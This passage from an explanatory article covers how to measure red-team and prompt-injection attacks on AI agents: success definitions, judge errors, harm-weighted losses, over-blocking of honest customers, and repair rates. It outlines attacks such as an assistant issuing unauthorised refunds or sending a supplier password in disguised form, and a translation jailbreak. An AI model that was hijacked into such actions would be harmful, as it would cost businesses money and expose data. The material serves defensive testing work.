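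*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all k tries work. This measures how reliable the attack is, which is useful to an engineer trying to reproduce a finding. But an attacker who wants one refund from a shop needs only one try to work, so a fix that merely makes the attack unreliable may score very well on this measure and still leave the shop exposed.

### Who decides that an attack worked

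In most of the hypothetical engagement's scenarios, payment and email records show whether an attack succeeded, for example whether money was transferred. When the harm is in the text itself, the replies have to be judged, usually by a program if there are thousands of them.

The choice of scoring program can decide the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models. One kind translated a forbidden request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A check that counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success found that this attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases. A language model that also judged whether the reply was specific and convincing found 4 successes in 150. In many cases, the tested model had neither refused nor tried to answer. One model merely translated the request back into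 English in 31 of its 50 final replies.

More tries make an unreliable check less accurate, since each reply is another chance for a false alarm. The same researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, unaltered, 100 times each. On a single try, none had succeeded by any of three checks. Over 100 tries, the refusal-phrase check counted all 50 requests as successes, and the language model counted half. One of the researchers read the replies and, using an informal standard, estimated that about 42% of the requests had succeeded. So repetition alone did produce harmful answers, but for fewer than half of the requests that the refusal-phrase check counted.

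A fix can also change how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

T × α + F × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. They give an example of two systems that attackers beat equally often, 50% of the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge's mistakes on one system are mostly missed successes and on the other mostly false alarms, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%. The old and the repaired assistant are two such systems. A rewritten system prompt that only made the replies more guarded could appear to cut the success rate by 14 points without stopping a single attack.

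*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with people's ratings of replies that models had produced under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%, the same as guessing. The study overstates the problem for everyday use, because people rated only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are common and easy to judge. But the flagged replies are the ones counted in a success rate. Adding judges didn't help much. On some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a vote among them can't replace a person's rating.

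The testers in the invented engagement have few enough transcripts to read them all. Suppose their automated judge first reported 15 successes against the repaired assistant. After reading the transcripts, the testers remove four in which the assistant only quoted the instruction while refusing it, and add one the judge had missed, in which the assistant sent the password in disguised form. That leaves 12. In a larger test, they would read a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each version of the assistant and correct that version's success rate for the errors they found. They should also score the old and new replies with the same version of the judge, because an update to the judge between runs could by itself produce a difference.

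### Harm per success

CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate of 57% gives both the same weight. The file theft succeeded less often than most of the other goals, but a company would still worry about it more than about the email.

The testers therefore break down their results by goal and ask the shop what each success would cost.

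| Goal (20 scenarios each) | Assumed loss per success | Successes, old version | Successes, repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund to the customer's own card | $40 | 20 | 2 |
| Refund to someone else's card | $150 | 18 | 2 |
| Supplier password sent to an outsider | $20,000 | 10 | 8 |
| All successes | | 48 | 12 |
| Total loss | | $203,500 | $160,380 |

The number of successful attacks fell by three-quarters, but the loss fell by only about a fifth. The detector learned to flag tickets about money but rarely flagged requests for a password. The average successful attack now costs the shop about three times as much as before.

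The $20,000 per leaked password is a guess, so the shop should check how much the result depends on it. At $2,000, the total loss would fall by 30% instead of 21%. Under either guess, the next repair should keep the password page out of the assistant's reach, for instance by running the wiki search with the customer's permissions.

Most reports give findings a severity label instead of a sum of money. *Finding States*, documentation from the penetration-testing company Cobalt, describes a label based on both the likelihood of an attack and its effect on the business. Such a label helps in deciding what to fix first, but it is harder to use for judging a fix. If the attack's success rate falls, the severity may fall with it, and a reader who sees both may count one improvement twice.

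Multiplying a harm score by a likelihood score, each out of five, has a similar drawback. A harm of 5 with a likelihood of 1 gets the same result as a harm of 1 with a likelihood of 5, so a rare leak of every customer's address would rank the same as frequent rude poems. Reporting likelihood and harm side by side is safer. The factors OWASP lists for agents, such as whether anyone can undo the damage, count toward harm, and a better detector doesn't change them.

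### Honest customers who get blocked

An assistant that refuses every ticket has an attack success rate of zero, so the testers also send 200 harmless tickets to each version. The old assistant handles 184 correctly and the repaired one handles 150. If the shop receives 3,000 tickets a week, the fix sends roughly 500 more to staff.

The shop finds this unacceptable and loosens the detector until the assistant handles 178 of the 200 harmless tickets. A common mistake would be to report that result alongside the 12 successful attacks, which came from the strict setting, and so describe an assistant that nobody has run. The testers have to repeat the adaptive attack at the new setting, where it succeeds in 19 of 60 scenarios. That is still far fewer than 48, and it is the figure the manager should report to the board.

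Each harmless ticket needs its own outcome check, because an agent can reply politely even when the refund never arrives. Customers' real requests need the same check during an attack. *Cortex* does not report how many runs were both secure and useful, because a marker in the transcript cannot independently confirm that the agent finished the legitimate task.

### How long a result lasts

The figure of 19 out of 60 applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and detector setting. The same model can behave very differently in another set-up, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the tests that VentureBeat reported.

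Test copies drift from production. For example, the live detector may never have received the new setting, or tickets that arrive by email may bypass the detector. Comparing version numbers and settings catches some of these differences. With permission, the testers can also send the live system a few attacks that the copy blocked, modified to have a harmless goal such as making the assistant add an odd word to its reply. If any of them gets through, the retest results don't apply to the live assistant.

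Even a perfectly matched test goes out of date as the system changes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends repeating such tests in cycles, especially after a change to an application's structure. Suppliers can also change the model, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models from its experiments partly because suppliers often update or withdraw them without notice. A shop can ask its supplier for a fixed version that will stay available until a stated date. Giving the assistant a new tool can raise exposure even if the attack success rate stays the same, because a successful attack can then do more harm.

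After a small edit to the prompt, rerunning the saved attacks and the harmless tickets may be enough. Switching to a new model requires more testing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, with at least one success against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. So if the shop moves to a stronger model, its saved attacks will probably fail, but this will show little about the new model's own weaknesses. If it moves to a cheaper and weaker model, the saved attacks are a better test, and some will probably succeed.

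### Whether findings get repaired

Clients have to attempt a fix before anyone can test whether it worked. *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), by the research firm Cyentia Institute with Cobalt, draws on more than 16,500 of Cobalt's penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. In tests of AI and language-model applications, 32% of findings were high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Clients resolved only 38% of those high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test. The previous edition, *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), put the resolved share at 21%.

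Comparing this with other software takes some care. The 2026 report also states that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 38%, which is the rate for a pool of findings. If nine organisations each repair nine of ten findings and a tenth repairs 10 of 200, the typical organisation repairs 90%, but only 31% of all findings are repaired. The 2025 edition allows a fairer comparison. It gives 69% for serious findings from all tests together and 21% for those from AI tests, which suggests that AI findings get repaired much less often.

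The rise from 21% to 38% is encouraging, but it may be partly because clients have had another year to deal with the older findings. The two editions also cover different periods, ten years in one and five in the other.

The published summaries of the report don't define "resolved". In Cobalt's current documentation, a finding is "Fixed" when testers can no longer reproduce it and "Accepted Risk" when the client chooses not to fix it. An older version, which Cobalt last changed in June 2023, used "Resolved" for a group of three states. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a Cobalt press release, describes the 38% as issues "being fixed", which suggests that accepted risks don't count. If they do count, the share of flaws that were repaired is below 38%.

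Even a "Fixed" status is weaker evidence for a language model than for a website. Suppose an injection works 20% of the time and the client changes nothing. A tester who retries it once has an 80% chance of failing to reproduce it and could mark it as fixed. The tester would need 14 failed tries in a row to bring the chance of that mistake below 5%. Cobalt's definition doesn't give a number of tries, so a client should put one in the contract.

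Cobalt has an interest in these results because it sells penetration tests, and the report's main advice is to buy them continuously. The Cyentia Institute did the analysis, which gives some protection against bias, but Cobalt supplied the data and all the organisations were its customers. Cobalt also rounds in its own favour in its marketing. Its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives a ratio of two serious AI flaws left open for every one fixed, but a 38% repair rate means about 1.6. These problems don't cast doubt on the low repair rate, because a seller of tests gains little from publishing evidence that its customers ignore most of the worst findings.

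In the press release, Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low rate largely to flaws inside the models, which clients often can't fix themselves. That fits what is known about prompt injection, but it only partly excuses the low rate, because clients can still limit what a flawed model is able to do. The shop can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can cap refunds, and a retest should then fail to reproduce a finding about refunds. Ollmann similarly advises clients to block a vulnerable model's access to their data.

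Speed varies even more than completeness. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) measures speed by half-life, the number of days it takes to repair half of all findings, including those that remain open. For high-risk findings of every kind, the half-life was 10 days for the best tenth of organisations and 249 for the worst. An average repair time would hide this difference because it leaves out unrepaired findings. An organisation that fixes four of ten flaws in five days and never repairs the rest has an average of five days but no half-life, because it never reaches half. Managers may not notice slow or missing repairs. In the accompanying survey, 57% of senior executives believed that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of the people doing the work.

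Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) doesn't show whether assessments lead to fewer real incidents, because the published results don't compare organisations that commission assessments with those that don't. In the survey of 450 security professionals, 19% reported an AI-related incident, 18% weren't sure and 19% preferred not to answer. A simple comparison could mislead anyway, since companies that test more probably notice more incidents, and some start testing because they have just had one. A convincing study would follow similar companies from before their first assessment and count incidents using a source that doesn't depend on the companies noticing them, such as insurance claims.
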